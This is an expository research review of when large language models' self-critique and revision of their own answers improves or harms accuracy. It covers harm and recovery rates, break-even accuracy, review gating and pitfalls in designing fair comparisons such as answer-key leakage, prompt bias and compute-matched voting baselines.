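# Where AI self-critique is reliable, and how to measure it

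## What self-critique is and why its value is disputed

In self-critique, a large language model reviews an answer it has already given and usually revises it. This requires no extra training, only another prompt to the same model. Much of the literature calls it self-correction or self-refinement. A review can correct a wrong answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and since 2023 researchers have disagreed about which happens more often and under what conditions.

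### Answer, critique, revision

Suppose a user asks a model to schedule three one-hour meetings between 9:00 and 12:00. Ana has to leave at 11:00, Ben arrives at 10:00, and Chloe is free only between 10:00 and 11:00. No two meetings may overlap. The model proposes Ana at 9:00, Ben at 10:00 and Chloe at 10:00. The user then asks the model to check its schedule against the conditions. Each meeting falls within that person's hours, but Ben's overlaps with Chloe's. Chloe cannot move, so the model moves Ben to 11:00, and the new schedule meets every condition.

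The model can get this check wrong even though the prompt contains all the information it needs. It might overlook the overlap and approve the first schedule. Or, given the corrected schedule, it might misread Ana's departure time as her arrival time, report a fault that does not exist and spoil the schedule.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop in general form. A model is given a task and writes a draft. The same model is then given the task and draft and told to write feedback. Finally, it is given all three and told to write a better draft. The cycle repeats until it reaches a fixed limit (four rounds in the paper's experiments) or the feedback indicates that nothing is left to fix. Each revision prompt also includes the earlier drafts and feedback, which is meant to keep the model from repeating its mistakes.

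Other researchers use shorter versions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked for an answer and then a revised answer on logic problems and word games, with no critique step in between. On longer reasoning questions, they added a separate written critique before the revision.

Suppose the user instead asks for an essay arguing that the best moral theory is utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. On review, the model can check the length and look for paragraphs that contradict each other, but it cannot check the thesis the way it checked the meetings, because nothing in the prompt settles whether the thesis is right.

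*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls questions of this kind conceptual: they have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method of resolution, yet people can make progress on them by weighing arguments. It also holds that an argument is easier to judge than the conclusion it supports, especially when the reader knows what the argument responds to. For instance, an objection about infinite amounts of well-being has some force against a general defence of utilitarianism and almost none against a defence that covers only finite cases. A reviewer of the essay can therefore assess its arguments, but has no fault to point to that any reader could confirm in a few seconds, like the overlap between Ben and Chloe.

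### Where the review gets its information

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a review in which the model relies only on its own abilities. Self-critique is intrinsic in the same sense when it uses no new information from tools, documents, people, other models or an answer key. The meeting example is intrinsic because both passes work from the same conditions. It would no longer be intrinsic if the model opened Ben's calendar during the review and found a dentist's appointment. A review in a new session with the same model is still intrinsic if the session contains only the task and the draft.

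*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, lists code interpreters, proof assistants, search engines, human comments and stronger models among the sources that researchers have used for externally informed reviews. These reviews are often more useful in practice than unaided ones, but an improvement after such a review is no evidence that the model would have noticed the fault alone. When a program fails a test, for example, the test has found the fault, and the model only has to repair it.

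Intrinsic review is circular because the model checks its answer using the same knowledge that produced it. If a model gives the wrong birthplace for a politician because it never learned the right one, rereading the answer cannot supply the missing fact. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of language feedback, and add that a critic with the same blind spots as the writer will tend to miss the same errors. Tools avoid this circularity, but a model can still misinterpret their output, for example by attributing an accurate error message to the wrong line of code.

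A second model is also an external source, and its effect can differ sharply from that of self-review. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compares the two in a pipeline where a reviewer accepts or rejects an answer and the original model then revises it. Self-review caught the largest share of errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers (18 answers), and accuracy did not rise significantly. Only a reviewer from a different model family produced a significant gain, although it caught fewer errors. The numbers are small, so the exact rates are imprecise, but the comparison is a reason not to apply results about one kind of review to the other.

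### Checking before the first answer

Reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer, often check themselves without being asked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how this behaviour can arise. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward depended on a correct final answer and a set format, not on the content of the working. As training went on, the working grew longer and came to include verification and fresh attempts, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

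Self-correction is now common in thinking-oriented models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports it in roughly 21–55% of their responses, versus 3–15% for comparison models.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models rarely change an answer once they have reached one. The study located every candidate answer in the working of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and checked whether the text that followed changed it. More than 90% of these later passages left the answer as it was, right or wrong, and usually less than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first candidate made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of everything the models generated, but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. These figures leave out errors that a model catches before its first candidate, so they cover only the rechecking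 of finished answers.

A requested second pass starts after the model has committed to an answer, when a new prompt asks it to look again. Errors that the model removes before answering are no longer there for the second pass to find. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) gives this as the most likely reason that two coding models, Claude and Codex, had opposite outcomes when each reviewed its own draft. Claude Opus 4.7, running at high reasoning effort, may already have caught most of what a reviewer could find by reading the code. Stav and colleagues suggest something similar for the strongest models in their experiments, which gained less from review than weaker ones, though a model that starts near the top of the scale also has less room to gain.

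### From early optimism to "it depends on the task"

The case for self-critique starts from how people write. A person drafts a curt email asking a colleague for data, rereads it and softens the tone. Madaan and colleagues let models review and revise their own drafts in the same way, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, although almost none in mathematics. The optimism rested on the plausible hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

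Huang and colleagues responded by asking why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one in the first place. They argued that a good prompt should already draw out the model's best response, and that asking for criticism lengthens the prompt without adding anything that helps solve the problem. It may even push the model away from a good answer. In their experiments, accuracy on reasoning questions fell when models reviewed their own answers without an answer key. They limited their conclusion to reasoning and left open that models might do better at adjusting style or removing harmful content. The 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues similarly concluded that prompting alone had not reliably produced successful self-correction, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering.

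The question Huang and colleagues asked has an answer for some tasks. In Boolean satisfiability, for example, the solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding such a setting may require a long search, while checking a proposed one only requires going through the clauses one at a time, so a model could easily fail at the search and succeed at the check. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many tasks are easier to check than to solve, and whether models do the easier check correctly.

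Self-critique can lower accuracy even when the prompt states the conditions as explicitly as in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, about planning trips, meetings and calendars. The prompts included all the necessary flight connections and travel times. On the trip problems, the researchers asked models to check their itineraries and fix any mistakes. Accuracy dropped in every model they tested, and it dropped more in GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro than in the weaker GPT-3.5.

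Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, found the opposite on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3%. For the critique, they gave the model the conditions each move requires and asked it to check the moves in order, working out the state of the blocks after each one. The two teams used different tasks and different checking instructions, but both used versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a new generation of models cannot be the main explanation for the opposite results.

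In most papers from 2026, researchers start from this variation instead of looking for a single verdict. Stav and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the models' results. On satisfiability problems, review eliminated an average of about 66% of the initial errors. But the researchers chose tasks where they thought a second pass might help, so the pooled gains are weak evidence that it would help on an arbitrary task.

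*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports less favourable results for 29 openly available models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, it lowered accuracy in 10 of 28, and some models improved greatly. Zhang concludes that researchers should evaluate each combination of model, task and protocol separately.

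### Domains and protocols

If the value of self-critique depends on the task, it helps to group tasks by how they can be checked. In this report, a domain is a class of tasks that can be checked in the same way. A single subject, such as the study of voting, can contain more than one domain. We can use proof to determine whether a given set of axioms for a voting rule is inconsistent, but the question of which properties a voting rule ought to have is what Cooper and colleagues call conceptual. A model that reviews its proofs well may be no use as a critic of its own views on fairness.

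A single benchmark can also include several domains, and its overall average then hides the differences between them. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, one of the collections that Stav and colleagues used, contains 23 kinds of problem. Averaged over the five models, self-critique raised accuracy by 16.2 percentage points on zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from a list of clues who owns or does what, and lowered it by 4.3 points on movie recommendation.

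The researchers had two other models rate how easily each kind of problem could be verified and how much reasoning it required. Gains tended to be larger for problems with higher ratings on either scale, and the correlation was somewhat stronger for verifiability (0.65) than for reasoning (0.54). Ease of verification is a useful guide to where self-critique will help, but both correlations are loose. Zebra puzzles scored only 36 out of 100 for verifiability and still gained the most, while a set of geometry problems that scored 90 for reasoning lost 2.1 points.

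A protocol is the exact procedure of the review: the prompts, the number of rounds, the token budget (the amount of text the model may generate) and the rule for accepting a revision. These details sometimes decide the outcome. In one of the runs that Zhang examined, the model OLMo-3-7B answered 533 of 1,319 arithmetic problems correctly both before and after the review. The protocol replaced an answer only when the model explicitly called for a change. The model voted to keep its answer in 869 cases, and the protocol kept it by default in another 432. An experimenter who saw only the two totals might conclude that the model's revisions were harmless, even though the protocol had accepted very few of them.

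The wording of the review instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different review instructions for the same initial BoolQ answers. All five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral instruction lowered it the least, and instructions that pressed the model to switch its answer lowered it more.

The effects of reviewing in a fresh session or adding a second round of review are less certain. A reviewer in a fresh session cannot see the conversation that produced the draft, which might make it less likely to defend what it wrote. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyses an experiment on this idea and finds no significant difference between reviews in a fresh session and reviews in the original one. It also cites a related experiment in which a second round of review made performance worse and increased false alarms by 62%.

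### Three questions

The dispute leaves open where self-critique helps, how to measure that help, and what researchers do with the answer. These questions depend on one another. A claim about where self-critique works is only as reliable as the measurement behind it, and measurement is easiest in domains with an answer key, where models also have the most to check their work against.

The third question is practical. Developers have to decide whether a second pass is worth its cost and risk, and researchers have to decide which abilities to work on. Cooper and colleagues, for example, wanted models to become better at helping people reason about conceptual questions. They found that the main obstacle was the lack of known answers, so they focused on having experts rate 951 critiques of philosophical and political arguments by hand. This allowed a model's judgement of an argument to be compared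 with a person's.

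## Counting the errors a review repairs and the errors it introduces

A model's accuracy before and after a review shows whether the review helped overall, but very different reviews can produce the same totals. One review might change no answers, while another corrects 30 wrong answers and makes 30 correct ones wrong. To tell them apart, researchers have to mark each answer both before and after the review.

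### The four outcomes

Each answer falls into one of four classes: right both times, right and then wrong, wrong and then right, or wrong both times. The last class includes cases where the model swapped one wrong answer for another.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, used these classes to split self-correction into confidence, the ability to keep right answers, and critique, the ability to correct wrong ones. The harm rate, H, is the share of initially right answers that become wrong, and the recovery rate, R, is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. Yang and colleagues' "confidence level" is 1 − H, and their "critique score" is R. *S²R* (2025) calls H the "correct to incorrect rate" and R the "incorrect to correct rate", while Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls them corruption and correction.

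Zhang counted the four classes for Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly available model, on the 1,319 arithmetic problems of GSM8K. The model was right both times on 186 problems and wrong both times on 708. It went from right to wrong on 44 and from wrong to right on 381. The review therefore spoiled 44 of the 230 answers that were initially right (H = 19.1%) and repaired 381 of the 1,089 that were initially wrong (R = 35.0%). Accuracy still rose by (381 − 44)/1,319, or 25.5 percentage points.

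Many papers publish only the total number of right answers before and after review, which limits how many answers could have been repaired or spoiled but doesn't determine either count. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Reitich points out that only nine answers were wrong before the review, so it repaired between 0 and 9 answers, a recovery rate anywhere from 0 to 100%, and spoiled between 8 and 17. A small change in the total can also result from many repairs and many new errors. In one of Zhang's runs, Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216 after repairing 27 and spoiling 31.

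The same count works for tasks without a single correct answer, as long as a fixed rule can mark each output as a success or a failure. For example, a program that passes its tests counts as a success however its author wrote it. The rule must mark the output itself both before and after review. If a reviewer only approves or rejects an answer without changing it, the count gives rates of false approvals and false rejections instead of errors repaired and introduced.

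### Break-even accuracy

Let A be the initial accuracy. Wrong answers make up 1 − A of the total, and the review repairs a share R of them, which adds (1 − A)R to accuracy. Right answers make up A of the total, and the review spoils a share H of them, which subtracts AH. So:

change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH

This equation is exact for any set of answers that someone has marked twice. The review raises accuracy when (1 − A)R is greater than AH, which is the same as R > A(R + H). It therefore helps only when:

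A < R / (R + H)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K it is 64.7%, and the model started far below that, at 17.4%.

Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, had almost the same recovery rate on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, and it spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers (5.4%). Its break-even accuracy was therefore higher, at 86.5%, but it started above that, at 89.3%, so the review lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. It repaired 122 of 349 wrong answers and spoiled 159 of 2,921 right ones.

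The table shows all six settings that Zhang presents as representative cases with full transition counts. In Corr2Cause, one of the benchmarks, models must decide whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. The break-even accuracies are calculated from the transition counts.

| Model and benchmark | Initial accuracy | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even accuracy | Change (points) |
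|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 64.7% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 3.3% | 40.1% | 92.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 3.4% | 26.5% | 88.6% | +7.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 86.5% | −1.1 |

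OLMo-3.1-32B repaired a much smaller share of its errors on BoolQ than Llama-3.1-70B did, but it came out ahead because it changed so few right answers to wrong ones.

Much of the gain in the top row probably comes from a poor first pass. Yang and colleagues measured an initial accuracy of 71.0% on GSM8K for Llama3-8B, which is closely related to Zhang's model. They measured 91.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, while Zhang's figure is 21.7%. Such a wide gap between two tests of the same model suggests that Zhang's prompts, token limits or answer extraction caused the models to miss many problems they could have solved, which left easy errors for a second attempt to repair.

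Recovery rates from different benchmarks are also not directly comparable. A model that switches away from a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is automatically right, while on GSM8K it still has to find the right number. The two Llama models both recovered 35% of their errors, but the smaller one had the harder task. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) calculates that, on questions with four options, a model that drops its wrong first answer and guesses among the other three will recover a third of its errors by chance. Most of the five models in that study recovered less than this, even after being told in a prompt that their answer was wrong.

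### Why a strong model can lose

When a model is more accurate, a review has more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to repair. For a model with accuracy A, the review breaks even when its repair rate R is A/(1 − A) times its harm rate H. Reitich notes that this multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the review repairs every error.

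In Yang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers and corrected 23.9% of its wrong ones, which gives a break-even accuracy of about 88%. Because it started above that level, its accuracy fell, from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama3-8B changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, more than twice GPT-4 Turbo's share, but its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo's rates would have produced a gain of nearly 5 points from a starting accuracy of 71.0%.

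A high starting accuracy might also lower the recovery rate itself. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that strong models no longer make shallow errors, so their remaining errors are deeper and harder to correct. The results from Yang and colleagues only partially support this idea. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B started at 95.7% accuracy and repaired 7.5% of its errors, about half the share that the 7B version repaired. But Llama3-70B, which started at 90.7%, repaired 48.1%, slightly more than Llama3-8B.

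A strong model can avoid a net loss from review despite both effects. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on choosing among four designs for a system that runs language models. Each model could consult a simulator that recommended one of the designs, but the researchers had altered the simulator's code so that its recommendation was wrong on half of the problems. After choosing a design, the model reviewed its choice.

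GPT-6 Astra made 153 right choices out of 174 on the first pass. The review repaired 14 of the 21 wrong choices and spoiled one right choice, so accuracy rose from 88% to 95%. Because the harm rate was below 1%, the break-even accuracy, above which a review would introduce more errors than it repairs, was about 99%. GPT-5.6 Terra had more room for improvement, with only 89 right choices on the first pass, but its review repaired 17 choices and spoiled 15, a net gain of two.

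Terra repaired choices only when the simulator's recommendation was wrong, and spoiled them only when the recommendation was right. After the review, Terra rejected the recommendation more often in both cases, with little sign that it could tell them apart. These figures come from 58 problems that each model attempted three times. The review prompt also pointed models to the simulator's limitations and let them open files they had skipped, so some of the changes may be due to reading those files.

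*AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical observations, found that a second pass raised the accuracy of another strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, to 80% without changing any right answer to a wrong one. But the test covered only a few dozen items, too few to distinguish a harm rate of zero from one of several percent. That difference determines whether the review is worth running for a model that starts near 95% accuracy.

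### Putting a price on harm and computation

Repaired and spoiled answers carry equal weight in an accuracy score. Someone running a medical or legal service might want to give spoiled answers more weight, for instance if users put more trust in answers that have passed a review. Suppose a spoiled answer does w times as much harm as a repaired answer does good. The net benefit per question is then (1 − A)R − wAH, and the break-even accuracy becomes R/(R + wH).

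Review repaired 130 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's answers on GSM8K and spoiled 44, raising its accuracy by 6.5 points. The break-even accuracy is 92.0% with w = 1 and 79.3% with w = 3. The model started at 79.5%, so with w = 3 the review is not worth running. The counts give the same result, since 3 × 44 is 132, slightly more than 130. In general, a review is worth running only if w is smaller than the ratio of repaired to spoiled answers, which is about 8.7 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K.

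A review also has to justify the computation it uses. If k is the computation needed to review one answer, expressed in the same units as the value of a repaired answer, a review is worthwhile only when the net benefit per question exceeds k. Llama-3.1-8B gained one right answer for every four problems it reviewed on GSM8K. OLMo-3.1-32B gained 56 right answers from 3,270 reviews on BoolQ, or one for every 58. Both reviews raised accuracy, but the second is hard to justify if a review takes about as much computation as the original answer and another improvement would take less. Zhang's formula for the value of a review includes a weight for harm and a term for computation, but the results are for equal weights and a computation term of zero.

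### How far the rates vary

Zhang's study covers 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Besides the losses on BoolQ and GSM8K described earlier, revision lowered accuracy in 9 of 26 cases on Corr2Cause. The largest gain was on Corr2Cause, where Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the largest loss was on BoolQ, where Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5%.

Some of these figures may be poor measures of reasoning. Guessing on a yes-or-no benchmark should give about 50%, so a score of 30.5% means that the model either reversed many right answers or gave many unreadable revised answers, which Zhang counts as wrong. Qwen3-Coder's large gain on Corr2Cause may only reflect a move towards the more common answer. Three other models had an initial accuracy of exactly 84.77% there, most likely because each gave the same answer to every question, and Qwen3-Coder's improved score of 83.7%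 is close to that level.

Harm rates can differ between subjects even for the same models. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) used questions that a reviewing model had answered correctly and a second model incorrectly. When the reviewers checked their own answers without seeing the second model's, they kept 467 of 468 right answers in mathematics (a harm rate of 0.2%) and 449 of 493 on knowledge questions (8.9%). If the recovery rate were 10% in both subjects, break-even accuracy would be about 98% for mathematics and 53% for knowledge. These rates may not apply to ordinary questions because of how the study selected its sample.

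Changing the review instructions usually moves both rates in the same direction. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of asking Llama3-8B to review its BoolQ answers. Asking the question again gave a harm rate of 14.0% and a recovery rate of 29.8%. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered them to 3.9% and 8.9%, and a prompt that asked for errors raised them to 45.4% and 62.3%. The prompt that asked for errors repaired the most answers, but at the model's initial accuracy of 62.3%, these rates imply a loss of about 5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with a gain of 2.5 from asking the question again. Including more examples of successful correction in the prompt also made the model better at repairing errors and worse at keeping right answers.

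In Zhang's BoolQ tests, the instructions that pressed the model to switch its answer also added more spoiled answers than repaired ones. Such instructions make the model change more answers without making it better at choosing which to change. Zhang gives no margins of error for this comparison, so small differences between the wordings may be due to chance.

Because the rates vary so much, a developer cannot measure them once and treat them as a property of the model. Reitich measured correction and corruption rates on arithmetic problems at five levels of difficulty, showing the model a worked solution before it answered again. The average rates predicted accuracy well on a new sample with the same mix of levels, but could predict it poorly when the mix changed. Using separate rates for each level reduced the average error. On ordinary GSM8K problems, which come without difficulty labels,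 visible features of the text explained only a little of the variation.

Extra material in the prompt can also increase the number of errors a model introduces. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When he added a supporting file written by another model, the revising model broke 100. He kept the revising model, the main instruction and the tests the same.

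### Repeating the review

The break-even accuracy is also where repeated reviews lead if H and R stay constant. Below it, each round repairs more answers than it spoils, and above it, each round spoils more than it repairs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the path. If A* is the break-even accuracy and A₀ the initial accuracy, then accuracy after t rounds is:

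A* − (1 − H − R)ᵗ (A* − A₀)

At its GSM8K rates, Llama-3.1-8B would rise from 17.4% to 43.0%, 54.7% and 60.1% over three rounds, then level off near 64.7%. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B would fall from 89.3% towards 86.5%. The level a model approaches does not depend on its starting accuracy. A perfect check would never change a right answer to a wrong one, so H would be zero and accuracy would approach 100% for any recovery rate above zero.

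Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds for eight models on eight benchmarks. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones. When they artificially changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy still settled at about the same value.

The assumption of constant rates fits their procedure well, since in each round the model saw only its latest answer and the prompt repeated the question. It is less plausible when the model sees its earlier critiques, or when the first round has repaired the easy errors and left the harder ones. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* ran up to five passes and found that revisions after the first added almost nothing new. A developer using the formula should check the rates again in the second round.

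### Deciding which answers to review

A review that lowers accuracy on average may still repair many answers, so it might help to review only the answers likely to benefit. Zhang tested this with gates, small statistical models that determine whether to run the review. A gate uses features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, the answer's length and whether it is in the right format. It learns from examples with known answers, where a review either repaired or spoiled the result. Because the gate runs before the review, it can also save computation.

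A gate can easily do better than never reviewing but worse than always reviewing, or the reverse. Compared with never reviewing, it gains the repairs made by the reviews it allows and loses the right answers those reviews spoil. Compared with always reviewing, it keeps the right answers that the blocked reviews would have spoiled and loses the repairs they would have made.

The gate helped most clearly with Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, where accuracy was 80.8% without review, 72.3% with a review of every answer, and 86.0% with the gate. Llama-3.1-8B reached 43.6% on GSM8K with the gate, only 0.6 points more than with a review of every answer, so nearly all of the improvement came from the review itself. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B stayed at its initial 56.1% with the gate, missing the entire 27.6-point gain it made without the gate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached 71.3% on the same benchmark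 with a gate and 77.8% without one.

Successes were concentrated on BoolQ. In a separate comparison, gates that used all the available features beat both simple alternatives in 19 of 25 runs on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. The median improvement over never reviewing was half a point or less on each benchmark.

Zhang also used development data to choose one policy for each model and benchmark: never review, always review, or use the gate. On new questions, the chosen policy still did worse than the initial answers in 10 of the 82 cases.

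Zhang describes the results for gates and policy choices as "exploratory". For some results, the surviving records do not establish which version of the gate was used or whether the test questions were separate from those used to develop it. If they overlapped, the gates would look better than they are. Three results are also internally inconsistent, because the gate supposedly sent every answer for review, yet its accuracy differed from that of always reviewing. The counts of repaired and spoiled answers are more reliable, although Zhang could recheck them against individual answers in only two GSM8K runs. The study also leaves out the leading commercial models, and its gates must be trained on questions with known answers.

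## Designing a test that isolates the effect of self-critique

Counting repairs and harms measures what changed between two passes, but not whether the critique caused the change. A second pass usually also adds computation, a different prompt and another chance to state the answer in a readable format. In 2023, Huang and colleagues re-ran several published methods under fairer conditions and found that the gains disappeared. Kamoi and colleagues found similar faults across the literature a year later.

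### The answer key and the two prompts

Huang and colleagues first repeated earlier experiments that used the answer key to decide when to stop, asking the model for a revision only if its answer was wrong. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep an answer, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one review and was 41.8% after two.

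The answer key prevented reviews from changing right answers to wrong ones, so even lucky guesses raised the score. Two rounds of random guessing among the untried options would correct half of the wrong answers and bring accuracy to 87.9%, close to what the reviews achieved. Kamoi and colleagues call such set-ups "unrealistic" because someone who already has the answers doesn't need the model to find them.

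A weak first prompt can also create a false gain. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly say that every concept had to appear, while the review prompt asked which ones were missing. Review raised the share of concepts covered from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction to the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8%, and the same review lowered this to 75.1%.

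Kamoi and colleagues call a comparison "unfair" if the review uses helpful information that the first attempt could have had too. In some studies of harmful text, for example, the first prompt didn't include an instruction to avoid it. A search engine could also have helped with the first draft, so reserving it for the review inflates the measured gain. A code interpreter can fairly be reserved for the review, since it has nothing to run until the model has written a program.

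The review prompt can bias the result in the other direction. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) replied to Huang and colleagues that "find problems with your answer" implies there is a problem. In its example, a model correctly answers that a snake in tall grass is in a field. After looking for problems, the model notes that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest".

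With this prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.9% to 66.3%. With a neutral prompt, it was 76.0%. The neutral prompt raised all four models' average accuracy across six benchmarks, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Removing the hint therefore prevented most of the loss but produced little gain. Balanced wording doesn't always prevent a loss, however. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect", its accuracy on GSM8K still dropped from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round.

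Another possible cause is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Liu and colleagues kept the first answers fixed and raised the temperature only for the review. GPT-3.5 did worse as the temperature rose, while GPT-4 was stable. Huang and colleagues had run GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, which may explain part of its sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA.

Liu and colleagues also cautiously suggest that larger models review better. On GSM8K, a neutral review raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 by 14 points, from 74.5%, and that of the 3-billion version by 0.3 points, from 85.2%. But the larger model's faulty first pass probably left many errors that were easy to fix, as in some of Zhang's GSM8K runs.

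### More computation than the baseline

Self-critique uses extra computation, which can raise accuracy even without any critique. The simplest alternative use of that computation is self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same question and picks the most common one. Huang and colleagues compared it with debate, where copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single GPT-3.5 answer was right 76.7% of the time. A debate that used nine responses raised accuracy to 83.0%, but a vote over nine independent responses raised it to 88.2%.

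*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared each method with a vote among answers that used the same number of generated tokens. To estimate how accurate voting would be for any number of tokens, Mirzaei drew 16 answers to each question and used random subsets of them. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In 36 comparisons on two sets of mathematics problems, no method did significantly better than voting, and voting did significantly better in ten.

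On GSM8K with the largest model, Self-Refine used about as many tokens as five answers and scored 88.7%, compared with 92.3% for voting. A single answer also scored 88.7%, and Self-Refine matched the accuracy of a single answer in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. Self-Refine therefore scored lower than voting mostly because voting improved accuracy, rather than because the critique reduced it.

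Comparing methods by their number of candidate answers can hide differences in how much computation they use. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reported that a small Qwen model scored 29.4% on competition mathematics with a vote over eight ordinary answers and 58.0% with a vote over eight refined answers. Each refined answer took 13 calls to the model, compared with one for an ordinary answer.

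*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, compared voting with a different revision method, using the same amount of computation for each. The two methods tied on three of five mathematics benchmarks, and voting won by up to 7.3 points on the other two. Revision tended to do better relative to voting where it repaired more answers than it spoiled (a correlation of 0.76).

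Refinement sometimes beats voting when both use a similar number of tokens. *CoRefine* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. On a hard set of competition problems, the method beat a vote over 20 answers by 11.7 points with nearly the same number of tokens. Its stopping rule may account for some of that advantage, so the result does not isolate the effect of critique.

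The baseline can also use too much computation for a fair comparison. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), a vote over 64 samples raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 50.0 to 52.2, while one review raised it only to 50.1. The vote used far more computation than the review, so these scores don't show which method works better with the same amount of computation.

Researchers also have to choose how to measure the resources each method uses. Mirzaei counted only generated text, which favours review because it leaves out the draft that the reviewer has to reread. Researchers could instead measure waiting time, which favours voting when the samples can run in parallel.

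### Misread, truncated and memorised answers

A program usually extracts the final answer from the model's text, for instance by looking for a box around it. In two of the settings that Bilal and colleagues tested with the model Gemma-4, only 37–41% of the first answers were boxed, compared with 98–100% after revision. The revision method beat voting by 7.0 to 14.5 points in those two settings, mainly because it fixed the format.

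The rule for applying a review can matter just as much. Zhang had Qwen2.5-32B review its arithmetic answers and say whether to keep or change each one. Accuracy was 37.1% when he followed those decisions and 0% when he scored the text of the reviews directly.

Token limits can cut off a model's reasoning before it reaches an answer. In Zhang's GSM8K run with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 650 of the 1,319 first attempts and 546 of the second attempts hit the limit, so the repairs and harms in that run don't reliably show how the model reviews a complete solution.

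A length limit can also affect one method more than another. Voting can still produce an answer when a few samples are unfinished, while a method that gives only one answer gets no credit if that answer is incomplete. In one method Mirzaei tested, the model chose the best of eight samples. With the 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, this method scored 2.4 points lower than voting across all questions, but 2.7 points higher on the questions that every method finished. The first comparison includes the effect of the limit, and the second leaves out many of the longer and harder questions.

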